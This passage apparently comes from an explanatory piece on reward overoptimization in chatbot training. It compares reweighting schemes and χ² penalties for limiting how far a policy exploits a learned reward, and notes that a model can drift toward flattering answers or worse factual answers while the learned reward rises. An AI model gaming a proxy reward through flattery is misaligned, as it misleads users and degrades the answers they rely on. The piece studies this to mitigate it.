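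For a chatbot that answers once, reweighting the answers can guarantee a gain in true reward even in the worst case. The true reward can be split into r times the learned reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Suppose each answer's probability is multiplied by 1 + c × (its learned reward in standard deviations from the average). This raises the learned reward by c and leaves the average of the remainder unchanged, so the true reward rises by r × c whatever the remainder is. Because probabilities can't be negative, c is limited. If the lowest-scoring answer is two standard deviations below average, c can't exceed 0.5, and with r = 0.8 the guaranteed gain is at most 0.4 standard deviations. The usual optimal policy multiplies by an exponential instead, which raises the learned reward more but gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, where the remainder can lower the true reward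 most.

Neither method requires a list of proxies, so both can limit the damage from features nobody thought to name. But both need a value for r, which nobody can measure directly because it is a correlation with an unobserved reward. A developer could estimate r from careful human ratings of the reference policy's answers. If the labels follow a proxy, the ratings will probably follow it too, so the estimate will be too high and the guarantee may fail.

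The guarantee also covers only the average over all prompts, so answers to factual questions can get worse while others improve. And a χ² penalty is much larger for a shift towards answers the reference policy rarely writes than for a shift towards faults it already shows often. If 20% of the reference policy's answers are flattering, raising that share to 40% gives a χ² divergence of only 0.25.
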